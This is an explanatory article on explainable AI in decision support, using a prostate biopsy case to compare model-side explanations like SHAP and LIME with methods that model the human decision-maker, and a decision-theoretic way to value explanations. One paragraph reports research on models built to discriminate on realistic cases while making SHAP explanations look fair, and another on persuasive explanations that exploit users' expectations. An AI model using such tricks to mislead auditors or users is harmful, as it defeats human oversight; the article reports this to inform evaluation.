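# Modelling the human decision-maker in explainable AI

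## What it means to explain an AI to the person who decides

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems perform too many interacting calculations for anyone to follow by inspection, so researchers have developed methods that produce an explanation to go with the output. Explanations are commonly used in decision support, where a trained system (the AI model) makes a prediction or recommendation and a person (the decision-maker) sees it and makes the final decision. Most explanation methods use only the AI model and the case being decided. A smaller line of research adds a human model, which is an explicit representation of the decision-maker's beliefs, reasoning, attention or responses that helps to make, choose or test explanations.

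Suppose a doctor sees a 66-year-old man with raised PSA, a blood protein that can increase with prostate cancer but also with an infection. His record also includes an MRI scan and a negative biopsy from three years ago. From this record, an AI model estimates his risk of serious cancer at 30 percent, above the 20 percent at which the hospital's software recommends a biopsy. An explanation appears beside the score. The doctor has to decide whether to do a biopsy, which may catch a cancer early but may also cause needless pain and infection.

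### Why the doctor keeps the decision

In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments with human participants, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that full automation is often undesirable in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice because of safety, ethical and legal concerns. They add that fully manual decisions can be slow and inaccurate, which is why people use an AI model to help them decide. A doctor, for example, may follow the model's prediction or ignore it.

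She may also have information that the AI model lacks. The patient mentions a urinary infection two weeks ago, which is not in his record and could account for much of the PSA reading. Facts that are relevant to the decision but available only to the person making it are called private information. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave hospital clinicians a diagnosis tool that used vital signs, and one clinician said she could not diagnose from those without the patient's context. Participants wanted examination notes and heart tracings even when the AI model had not used them.

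The doctor is also responsible for deciding whether to order the biopsy, and she answers to the patient for a needless procedure or a missed cancer. European law builds on this arrangement. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables the human overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it. For high-risk AI in medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028 under an EU amendment adopted in July 2026. Making overseers aware of over-reliance may do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause on over-reliance, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the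 problem.

American rules give the explanation a more direct legal role. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recounts that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software's purpose must include letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it. Both bodies of law set their standard by what the person can do with the output, and neither passage prescribes a type of explanation.

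### What the doctor might see

A feature attribution gives each input a signed score for its contribution to a prediction. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing these scores. The doctor would see a bar chart. It might start from 12 percent, the average prediction across patients, then add 14 points for the PSA level, 7 for the scan and 3 for age, and subtract 6 for the earlier negative biopsy, giving a prediction of 30 percent.

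A saliency map does a similar job for images by colouring the regions of the MRI scan that most influenced the prediction. The doctor might see a red patch over the left side of the gland. Lai and colleagues suspect that people find such maps noisier and more confusing than highlighted words.

Example-based explanations present earlier cases with known outcomes. Here the doctor would see three men with similar PSA levels and scans, two of whom turned out to have cancer.

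A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, if the patient's PSA had been 5 instead of 8, the score would have stayed under 20 percent and the software would not have recommended a biopsy. Here "no biopsy" is the foil, the alternative answer with which a contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer. The patient's actual PSA is still 8, but one of the clinicians whom Wang and colleagues observed found counterfactuals useful because they helped her rank the possible diagnoses.

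Rules give conditions that guarantee the output. The doctor might read that the score exceeds 20 percent whenever PSA is above 7 and the scan shows a suspicious area, regardless of the rest of the record.

Wang and colleagues point out that some of these formats repackage the same information, but the choice between them can matter a good deal to this doctor. She knows about the infection, and the bar chart and the counterfactual both draw her attention to PSA, the one input that the infection may have distorted, so she can discount the score accordingly. The saliency map doesn't help her do this. No method could work out from the record or the AI model that the bar chart suits her better, because that depends on what she knows.

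### Putting the person into the formula

Write x for the case, f for the AI model, y for its prediction (so that y = f(x)), and g for the method that produces the explanation e. A model-side explanation then has the form

e = g(x, y, f)

Everything in the brackets concerns the patient or the AI model. A specialist and a first-year resident get the same bar chart, and so do a doctor who has heard about the infection and one who has not. A method with a human model takes a further input:

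e = g(x, y, f, H)

H is whatever the method represents about the decision-maker. If two doctors differ in H, their explanations can differ too. H might instead describe an average urologist, in which case everyone sees the same screen, but the method has still taken a reader into account in computing it. A screen that lets the doctor click from one chart to another contains no H, since she does the choosing herself. A method can also use H at a later stage. For example, it could generate ten candidate explanations from x, y and f alone and then use H to predict which one will serve the doctor best. The procedure as a whole still has the second form.

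H could include beliefs, such as the doctor's own estimate of the risk before she saw the score. The method could then concentrate on where her view differs from the AI model's output. The clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study did something similar without help when they looked for attributions that departed from their expectations about which features should matter. H could also describe steps of reasoning, such as a habit of ruling out infection before considering cancer, or limits of attention. If a busy doctor reads only the first two bars, the order of the bars matters more than the accuracy of the ninth. H could include response tendencies, which are cruder and easier to observe, such as this doctor accepting nearly every score above 50 percent regardless of the explanation. It could also include her goals, such as how she weighs a missed cancer against a needless biopsy, or whether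 she wants to get better at reading scans herself.

H can represent that the doctor probably knows things about the patient that the record omits, and roughly which inputs those things would bear on. It will usually not contain the private information itself, because if the hospital's system had a record of the infection, the engineers could give that information to the AI model.

### From no human model to a formal one

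Standard forms of methods such as LIME and SHAP do not represent the decision-maker at all. Formal human models, which a computer can run, are at the other extreme. Much informal guidance falls between the two, with designers studying how people think and using that knowledge to shape their explanations.

The framework that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 is guidance of this middle kind. They complained that researchers had given little justification for choosing one explanation type over another, and they drew on philosophy, psychology and the literature on medical decisions for better reasons. Their framework has four modules, which cover how people should reason, how XAI methods generate explanations, how people actually reason (including their errors), and how explanations could support reasoning and reduce those errors. Designers can follow links between the modules from a reasoning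 goal or a known weakness to an on-screen feature. The framework explains errors using dual-process theory, which holds that people think partly by fast intuition and partly by slow analysis, and that the intuition can interfere with the analysis. Wang and colleagues propose specific remedies for four biases, which they took from a review of decisions in intensive care.

| Bias | How it could mislead the doctor | Explanation features that Wang and colleagues propose |
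|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The patient resembles a type she remembers, and she does not ask what else he resembles | Typical patients for each diagnosis, with their similarities to and differences from this one |
| Availability | A cancer she missed last month makes cancer seem more common than it is | The base rate of the diagnosis in the data |
| Anchoring | She fixes on 30 percent and stops considering alternatives | Attributions for several diagnoses side by side; counterfactual rules; tests of how the prediction shifts when inputs change |
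| Confirmation | She looks only for findings that support the diagnosis she already favours | Findings and their attributions before the prediction; the base rate |

Two of these remedies depart from common practice. One is to show the base rate, which is how common the condition is before considering anything about this patient. Designers often show the AI model's confidence in its prediction for the patient instead. The other is to put the findings first, whereas the familiar layout puts the prediction at the top and gives the reasons on request. Wang and colleagues base the advice about layout on research into diagnostic reasoning. Expert doctors tend to move from findings to a diagnosis, while novices more often start from a diagnosis and search for findings that fit, which leads to more errors.

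To try out the framework, they built a tool for intensive care. Its AI model predicted diagnoses from the first 24 hours of a patient's vital signs, and existing methods, including SHAP, generated the explanations. Fourteen clinicians from one hospital each worked through one or two patients while thinking aloud, in sessions of about half an hour. Most deliberately avoided the AI's diagnosis until they had formed their own; one wanted his own list of possibilities "instead of being influenced by system prediction". They then used the predicted risks and the attributions to look for alternatives. One clinician had seen the tool get his first patient right, so he started the second case with the AI's predictions, then looked at the attributions, and reached a mistaken diagnosis. Another participant thought it contradictory that the attributions showed systolic and diastolic blood pressure pushing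 a heart-attack prediction in opposite directions.

These sessions make the guidance plausible but do not show that it improves diagnosis. Wang and colleagues did not compare the tool with one that lacked the bias-related features. The participants were young, with an average of 2.9 years of work experience, and the study excluded wrong predictions and wrong explanations, the cases in which a doctor most needs help. Psychology influenced the designers' choice of g, but the running tool computes e from x, y and f, so a doctor who has anchored on the score sees the same screen as one who has not.

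A formal human model makes that knowledge part of the computation. H might be a set of probabilities that change with new evidence, a simulated reader with limited memory, or a statistical function fitted to past responses. Given a candidate explanation, H predicts what the doctor will believe or do. Researchers can compare that prediction with what real doctors believe and do, which is much harder with advice like "show the findings first". This precision also creates a risk that model-side methods do not have. If H wrongly represents the doctor as already alert to the PSA reading, the method may leave out the one bar she needed.

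### What counts as a successful explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on user studies, describes two divisions in earlier work on evaluation. One separates measures of the explanation itself from measures of its effects on users. The other separates metrics a computer can calculate alone from tests that need human participants. Three targets matter most for the doctor's case, and an explanation must meet a different standard for each.

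Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the AI model actually computed. Researchers can assess it by comparing the explanation e with the model f, without involving a reader. In forward simulation, a person predicts the AI's output for a case, and the experimenter checks the prediction against f(x) to measure understanding. Lai and colleagues found studies that use only this kind of task and never have participants make the decision itself. Decision quality is how good the person's final choices are, and researchers usually score it against the true outcomes over many cases. They can then count overreliance, where people follow the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance, where they reject it when it is right. The most demanding result is complementary performance, in which the person and AI together do better than either alone.

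An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the doctor gets a perfectly faithful chart with a bar for each of 200 entries in the record, she can't keep track of them all, so she can't predict the next patient's score and just relies on the one the AI model gives. She might instead get one short rule, that a high PSA means a high score. The model may combine dozens of inputs, in which case the rule describes its workings poorly, but the doctor will still predict its outputs well if most patients with high PSA get high scores.

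Good forward simulation does not guarantee a good decision either. The doctor may understand that PSA drives the score and be able to predict the 30 percent before seeing it. But if she takes the prominent PSA bar as confirmation of cancer and forgets the infection, she may order a biopsy the patient does not need. Forward simulation cannot detect this mistake, because correctly predicting the model's output counts as a success even when the output is wrong.

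A bad explanation can lead to a good decision by luck. Suppose the high score came from a harmless shadow on the scan, but the explanation wrongly attributes it to PSA. The doctor remembers the infection, repeats the blood test a few weeks later, gets a normal result and spares the patient a biopsy that would have found nothing. With the next patient, the same false explanation might lead her to dismiss a warning that came from a real tumour on the scan. This is one reason to judge decision quality over many cases.

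In medicine, a faithful explanation may also not be enough for a doctor to judge a model's prediction. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which an AI model imitates human judgement from tasks in which it may discover patterns that people do not recognise, such as detecting prostate cancer in MRI images. The right answer in that example depends on biology that the doctor cannot see in the image. A faithful saliency map may highlight a faint texture that she has never associated with cancer, but she will still not know whether it is a real sign of disease or a quirk of the training data.

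## The case for explaining only the AI model

A model-side explanation takes no account of what the doctor knows. Many researchers accept this limitation because they can check the explanation without guessing what anyone knows or thinks. The doctor, an auditor and a regulator can all use the same explanation, and nobody has adjusted it to please or influence its reader.

### Checking an explanation without a reader

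The argument about checking depends on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation reflects the AI model's reasoning. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because whether it is faithful has legal consequences.

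They conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, since anyone who understood the AI model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the AI model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they follow the AI model more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the AI model reached its output.

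A computer can test faithfulness more directly than a study with people can. In an erasure test, it deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the output changes, or deletes the lowest-ranked inputs and checks that the output stays the same. In tests with people, their prior beliefs also affect the results. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that forward simulation is easier when the AI model's predictions match what people already expect, so they may score well even if the explanation helped them little.

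Erasure and similar tests do not settle whether an explanation is faithful to the AI model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some inputs, because it simplifies the model, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validation as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe an AI model's decision process directly, so they use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and AI models. A defender of explaining only the AI model can reply that adding a human model would not remove this problem and would give researchers a second model to validate.

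### The same explanation for everyone

Suppose the patient complains about his biopsy and an auditor wants to know what the doctor saw. If the explanation method uses only the AI model, the auditor can rerun it on the stored record and get the same chart. If it also uses a model of the doctor, the auditor would need whatever the system had recorded about the doctor that day. With such a method, a regulator comparing two hospitals would have to work out whether their charts differed because of the AI models or the doctors.

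The worry about flattery comes from Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the AI model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user. People tend to understand an AI model better and trust it more when it matches their expectations. If researchers score explanations by how users respond, a user with mistaken expectations may give the best score to an explanation that repeats the mistake. A doctor who wrongly thinks age dominates the risk score might find a chart with a long age bar especially clear. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

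One of Herman's proposals is to produce a fully descriptive explanation first and then adapt it to the reader in a separate step, which keeps the trade-off between accuracy and ease of use under control. A hospital could then store the full chart for the auditor and show the doctor a shorter one.

A fixed explanation can still mislead everyone who reads it. A common way of computing SHAP scores runs the AI model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an attack that exploits this. Without needing to know anything about the reader, the attackers built AI models that discriminate illegally on realistic cases but behave differently on the unrealistic ones, so that the explanations look fair.

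### How Shapley attribution works

SHAP is the best-known attempt to derive an explanation from stated principles. Lundberg and Lee based it on the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017). In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the AI model's output for a given case and a baseline output. The method starts at the baseline, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Because the change can depend on the order, the method averages each input's changes over every possible order.

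Write v(S) for the AI model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one score per input, only this method meets three conditions. First, the baseline and the scores must sum to the AI model's output. Second, an input that is absent from the case must score zero. Third, if the AI model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score must not fall. None of these conditions involves a reader, which is much of the method's appeal to people who want an explanation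 of the AI model alone.

### Two AI models with one explanation

Two hypothetical AI models score loan applications from 0 to 1. AI model A approves a loan only if income is high and debt is low. AI model B adds 0.5 for high income and 0.5 for low debt.

| Applicant | Output of AI model A | Output of AI model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| High income, high debt | 0 | 0.5 |
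| Low income, low debt | 0 | 0.5 |
| High income, low debt | 1 | 1 |

The applicant has high income and low debt, so both AI models give 1. For A, the first input revealed adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each input averages 0.5 across the two orders. For B, each input adds 0.5 in either order. The two charts are therefore identical, with a baseline of 0 and two bars of 0.5.

Now the applicant's debt rises. A's output drops to 0 and B's to 0.5. A reader who treats the bars as parts of a sum will subtract the debt bar and expect 0.5, which is right only for B. Another reader, who thinks of lending rules as a list of requirements, will expect 0, which is right only for A. The chart satisfies Lundberg and Lee's conditions for both AI models, but a reader's conclusion about the changed application depends on an assumption about how the bars combine, which the chart does not provide.

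Larger AI models have the same problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods, including SHAP, whose scores sum to the difference from the baseline and treat each input separately when the AI model does. Their theorem applies when inputs have more than a few possible values and the AI model is about as flexible as an ordinary neural network. Under those conditions, for any two ways the output might respond to a change in one input, such as rising or falling, there are AI models that respond in each way but for which the method gives that input the same score. Someone who sees only the scores therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a random guess at how the output will respond.

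Their experiments suggest that this also happens outside the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images. People do read attributions this way in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

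Attributions also depend on which inputs the analyst decides to count. Kumar and colleagues analyse datasets that contain a copy of an existing column. Suppose the lender stores debt twice, and the method treats knowing either column as knowing both. By their formula, income's score for AI model A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while each debt column gets 1/6. Debt's total share falls from a half to a third, although the decisions are unchanged. An auditor and a doctor can share one explanation only after someone has made these choices for both of them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that even exact Shapley values can give weight to an input that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to one that is relevant.

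A defender of model-side explanation can accept all of this, because researchers found these faults by studying AI models and can fix some of them the same way. The lender can change the debt entry and run the AI model again to learn what happens when debt rises. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the question and then querying the AI model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could test whether an AI model responds to a small change in ten inputs, detecting over 90 percent of real effects with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply.

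### Does every method assume a reader?

In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) write, "All XAI methods have a learner model, explicit or implicit." The claim is part of Bayesian teaching, a framework that treats explanation as teaching. Their term "learner model" means a function from an explanation to the conclusion that a user draws from it. For SHAP, they identify this function as an additive linear model whose weights are the SHAP scores.

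In the loan example, that learner is the reader who adds up the bars. This reader recovers the output of 1 for the original applicant under both AI models, but predicts 0.5 after the debt rises, which is wrong for A. The example supports Yang and colleagues in one respect. Readers can learn about a changed case from the numbers only if they have some rule for using them, and SHAP's format suggests adding them.

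SHAP does not appear to contain a human model in the usual sense, because its calculation uses no facts about any person. The scores would be the same even if every reader reasoned about which features an outcome requires, rather than adding up each feature's contribution. The idea that readers add up contributions is better understood as an untested prediction about them. Limits on an explanation's length come closer to a human model. LIME, for instance, penalises complicated explanations, and Herman classes such simplification as persuasive because the right amount depends on the user.

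Yang and colleagues want researchers to test learner models on real users, including with explanations that the learner model predicts will do harm. Lundberg and Lee ran a different kind of test, which compared SHAP with people's own judgements. In one case, 30 people who already knew how a sickness score worked divided the credit for it between two symptoms. The score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom 1, and people's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods. But someone who saw only the two SHAP values might expect the score to drop from 2 to 1 when the cough went away, when it would actually rise to 5.

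### What an explanation can add to a prediction

To decide well, the doctor needs to know whether the AI's output is right. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation of the AI model cannot help with this unless the person also draws on their own intuitions about the task.

The task decision boundary divides cases by their correct answer, such as whether a man has serious cancer. The AI model's decision boundary divides them by the model's output. AI error is the set of cases between the two boundaries, where the output is wrong.

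An explanation computed from the AI model gives information about the AI model's boundary, so it can help a person work out a hidden prediction. Once the person can see the prediction, the explanation no longer has that benefit for the case at hand, and the remaining question is whether the prediction is correct. Chen and colleagues assume that the AI model has already made the best prediction it can, so an explanation derived from it has no further information about the right answer. Without an assumption about the person's intuitions, the explanation therefore cannot improve her understanding of the task boundary or of AI error beyond what the prediction gave her. They use "intuitions" to mean any knowledge or belief relevant to the task, including mistaken ones.

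Chen and colleagues conclude that when people do not already know the right answers, complementary performance is impossible without further assumptions about intuition. They illustrate the role of intuition with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. Highlighting "basketball" can show the alien that the AI model links that string of letters to the sports category, but the alien still cannot tell whether the link makes sense.

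A person with relevant intuitions can use the same highlight to judge whether the AI model used a sensible input and used it sensibly, much as the doctor did with the PSA bar.

To study intuitions, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged eight profiles that gave a person's age and education. The experimenters constructed a prediction and a highlighted feature to accompany each profile. For 106 participants, the labels read "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuitions. This group agreed with the predictions 70.64 percent of the time, compared with 54.32 percent for the 136 who saw the real labels.

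That gap is partly due to the study's design, because half of the predictions contradicted what most people would expect about education and income. The explanation's effect is clearer among the 70 participants who said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with predictions that fitted their expectations 90.71 percent of the time when the explanation highlighted education, and 83.57 percent of the time when it highlighted age. The predictions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the explanation.

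Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly validate their theorems. It measured agreement with invented predictions, so it cannot show whether anyone made better decisions, and it had no group without explanations. The seven-point difference also somewhat supports Herman's worry. People accepted a prediction more readily when the explanation matched what they already believed, and a method that had learned this tendency could exploit it.

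### What a defender can answer

Chen and colleagues' proof supports the claim that the person must have relevant intuitions, but not that the method must represent them. This is narrower than the claim in their introduction that effective explanations are impossible without incorporating human intuitions. The PSA bar that helped the doctor came from a method that explains only the AI model, and she supplied the relevant intuitions herself. The proof also allows an explanation to draw on more than the AI model. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the AI model was right on test cases where a given feature was important. That would give even the alien some evidence about errors, and computing it requires labelled cases but no model of the human.

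Similarly, printing all four rows of the table in the loan example would remove the ambiguity for every reader. But with 20 yes-or-no inputs, the table would have more than a million rows, and someone would have to choose the few that fit on a screen. A rule based only on the AI model can make that choice, for instance by showing the smallest change that reverses the decision. However, it will show the same row to a reader who already expected that result and to one who would have wrongly predicted the result in a different row.

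## Measuring an explanation against an ideal decision-maker

An explanation that corrects one reader's mistake may tell another reader nothing new. One way to measure the difference is to score people's decisions and compare them with the best decisions anyone could have made from the same information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman set out a framework for this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026). They value an explanation only by how much it improves performance on a specified decision. To work out how much improvement is possible, they imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker. They use her as a benchmark and do not claim that real doctors think as she does.

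### A biopsy decision in numbers

The framework needs a list of possible actions (biopsy or no biopsy), a list of possible states of the world (disease or no disease) and a utility, which is a score for each combination of action and state. It also needs the signals, meaning whatever the decision-maker can see, and the joint distribution of signals and states, which is how often each signal occurs with and without the disease.

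In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. Doing no biopsy has the same payoff for sick and healthy patients, because nobody learns the patient's true state without a biopsy. They set this payoff at 0.5 for demonstration. The expected payoff of a biopsy equals the probability of disease, so a biopsy is better when that probability is above 0.5. A hospital that recommends biopsies when the probability is above 20 percent is in effect setting the payoff for no biopsy at 0.2.

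Suppose the doctor can see two signs. Sign a is a suspicious area on the scan, and sign b is a raised PSA. The table uses invented figures.

| Scan (a) | PSA (b) | Share of patients | Disease rate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Raised | 0.2 | 0.90 | Biopsy |
| Suspicious | Normal | 0.2 | 0.70 | Biopsy |
| Clear | Raised | 0.2 | 0.30 | No biopsy |
| Clear | Normal | 0.4 | 0.05 | No biopsy |

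Overall, 40 percent of the patients have the disease. Without seeing either sign, the ideal decision-maker can biopsy everyone, which pays 0.40, or nobody, which pays 0.50, so she biopsies nobody. With both signs, she biopsies the patients with a suspicious scan and scores

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62

If she sees only the PSA result, she knows that 60 percent of patients with a raised PSA have the disease, compared with about 27 percent of the others. She biopsies the first group and scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54.

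These scores are values of the rational benchmark, R. For a signal V with possible values v,

R(V) = Σ p(v) × [the highest expected utility of any action, given v]

Here R is 0.50 with no signals, 0.54 with b alone and 0.62 with both. Nobody who sees only those signals can do better on average, however they decide.

### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed by a fixed method from the case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker if she already has both.

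1. Once x and y are known, e has only one possible value. That value is the same whether or not the patient has the disease.
2. By Bayes' rule, p(disease | x, y, e) = p(disease | x, y) × p(e | x, y, disease) / p(e | x, y). Both terms in the fraction equal 1, so seeing e leaves the probability of disease unchanged.
3. With the same probability, the same action is best and has the same expected utility.
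4. This is true of every patient, so it is true on average, and R(x, y, e) = R(x, y).

Guo and colleagues prove this using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that if someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the new signal cannot be worth more than the original. Their proof covers methods that always give the same explanation for the same case. The steps above also work for a method with some randomness, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the disease, because the two terms in the fraction are still equal.

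The prediction likewise adds nothing if the ideal decision-maker sees every input that the AI model uses, so R(x, y) = R(x). For example, an AI model might give a 70 percent risk for a patient with a suspicious scan and a normal PSA, but the decision-maker already knows that rate from the table.

This is a strong assumption, because the ideal decision-maker knows the full joint distribution and could write out a table like the one above for every combination of age, PSA, scan and history. A real doctor cannot, and a prediction is useful to her largely because it estimates a probability she does not know. The proof also assumes that the reader can see all of the AI model's inputs. If the model used a laboratory result that is missing from the doctor's screen, a bar for that result gives her a new fact about the patient.

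When the doctor does have the AI model's inputs, an explanation can help her only by making up for her own limits. She may not know how often the disease occurs with a given pattern, or she may have missed something in the record. Guo and colleagues add that a reader with no relevant knowledge, like the alien in Chen and colleagues' example, would need the explanation to state directly how likely the prediction is to be correct.

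The proof still applies with a human model, H, if H describes the doctor and contains no further information about the patient. An explanation computed from x, y, f and H then also has no value to the ideal decision-maker. The reason to include H is that it can help a method choose an explanation that suits a particular doctor's limits.

### What is possible, what is missing and what people gain

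Guo and colleagues define three values, which researchers can estimate in order.

The theoretic value is R(x) − R(no signal), the most that anyone could gain from using the case well. In the biopsy example it is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. It is the same for every explanation method and can be calculated before running a study. If it is tiny, no explanation can help much, and researchers should study a different decision. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that a weak result is hard to interpret without a carefully specified task, because the technique may have failed or the task may have been too easy or too hard for it to make a difference.

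The human-complementary value accounts for what people already do without the explanation. If the doctor biopsies only patients who have both signs, she scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. To find out how much information her decisions contain, the researchers give them to the ideal decision-maker as a signal. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reason in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* that if people use a piece of information, their decisions should vary with it.

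The ideal decision-maker now knows only whether the doctor chose a biopsy. Of the patients the doctor would biopsy, 90 percent have the disease, compared with 27.5 percent of the rest. She therefore makes the same choices as the doctor and also scores 0.58. The human-complementary value of the case is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04.

Suppose she also learns the PSA result. Among the patients the doctor would not biopsy, the disease rate is 30 percent if PSA is raised and about 27 percent if it is normal. Both rates are below 50 percent, so she changes no decisions and sign b adds 0, even though it was worth 0.04 by itself. If she learns the scan result instead, the disease rate is 70 percent among the patients with a suspicious scan whom the doctor would not biopsy. Giving them a biopsy scores 0.7 instead of 0.5. They are a fifth of all patients, so sign a adds 0.04 and raises the score to 0.62. An explanation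 for this doctor should therefore draw attention to the scan.

This value measures the information missing from a person's decisions, which can differ from the points the person loses. A doctor who always chose the worse action would score very badly, but the ideal decision-maker could find the better action by reversing her choices.

The behavioural value is the change in real people's average score when they see the explanation. Researchers estimate it by randomly choosing who sees the explanation. Suppose that, after the software highlights the scan, the doctor biopsies half of the patients who have a suspicious scan and a normal PSA. Her score rises to 0.60, so the behavioural value is 0.02, half of the available gain. If the software highlights PSA instead and she starts biopsying everyone with a raised PSA, her score drops to 0.54 and the behavioural value is −0.04.

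Guo, Hartline and colleagues used this kind of comparison on an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. They looked at seven video features, such as blurriness and flickering faces. Unaided people had more to gain from making better use of flickering faces than of any other feature, while the AI already used that feature well. Showing people the AI's predictions closed only part of that gap, so the researchers suggested explanations that direct attention to such features.

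Guo, Ustun and Hullman also estimated the values from hospital data on chest X-rays, with heart dysfunction as the disease. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline score. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar case each conveyed much less than that on their own, and none added much to the doctors' decisions. However, the researchers inferred those decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, so the result is weak evidence about how doctors decide on an invasive test.

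### How random highlights improved accuracy

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two published experiments with real participants. The first, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), asked people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. People without help were right 51.1 percent of the time, about as good as guessing, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's label were right 61.9 percent of the time.

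Other groups saw the label with an explanation. A heatmap shaded the ten words the AI model weighted most heavily. Examples showed two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. A random heatmap shaded ten words chosen at random.

In the second experiment, published in 2021, Bansal and colleagues asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. They compared four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts.

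| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deceptive reviews | Examples | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | All include or touch zero |
| Sentiment, beer | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | All but one include or touch zero |

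Guo and colleagues find the sentiment results unsurprising, because the explanations contained almost no useful information that was not already reflected in people's decisions. They suggest that researchers could find this out in advance by running a pilot without explanations.

The random heatmap is harder to fit into that account. It produced about 70 percent of the real heatmap's gain, although randomly chosen words reveal nothing about how the AI model reached its label or whether the label is right. It may have helped by leading people to follow the AI more often, which improves accuracy in this task even if they have no idea which labels to trust. Lai and Tan found that participants followed the AI 73.4 percent of the time with random heatmaps and 78.7 percent with real ones.

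Someone who accepted a random 78.7 percent of the AI's labels and rejected the rest would be right on 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or about 71 percent, of the reviews. Participants with the real heatmap scored 72.5 percent. By this calculation, only about one percentage point of their accuracy came from choosing which labels to follow.

Lai and Tan see the difference between 73.4 and 78.7 percent as a sign that people learned something from the real heatmap beyond a placebo effect. They may be right, but the real heatmap may also have been more persuasive because it highlighted more sensible words, without helping anyone spot a mistake. Participants in every group followed correct labels more often than incorrect ones, but this difference was statistically significant with the random heatmap and not with the real one.

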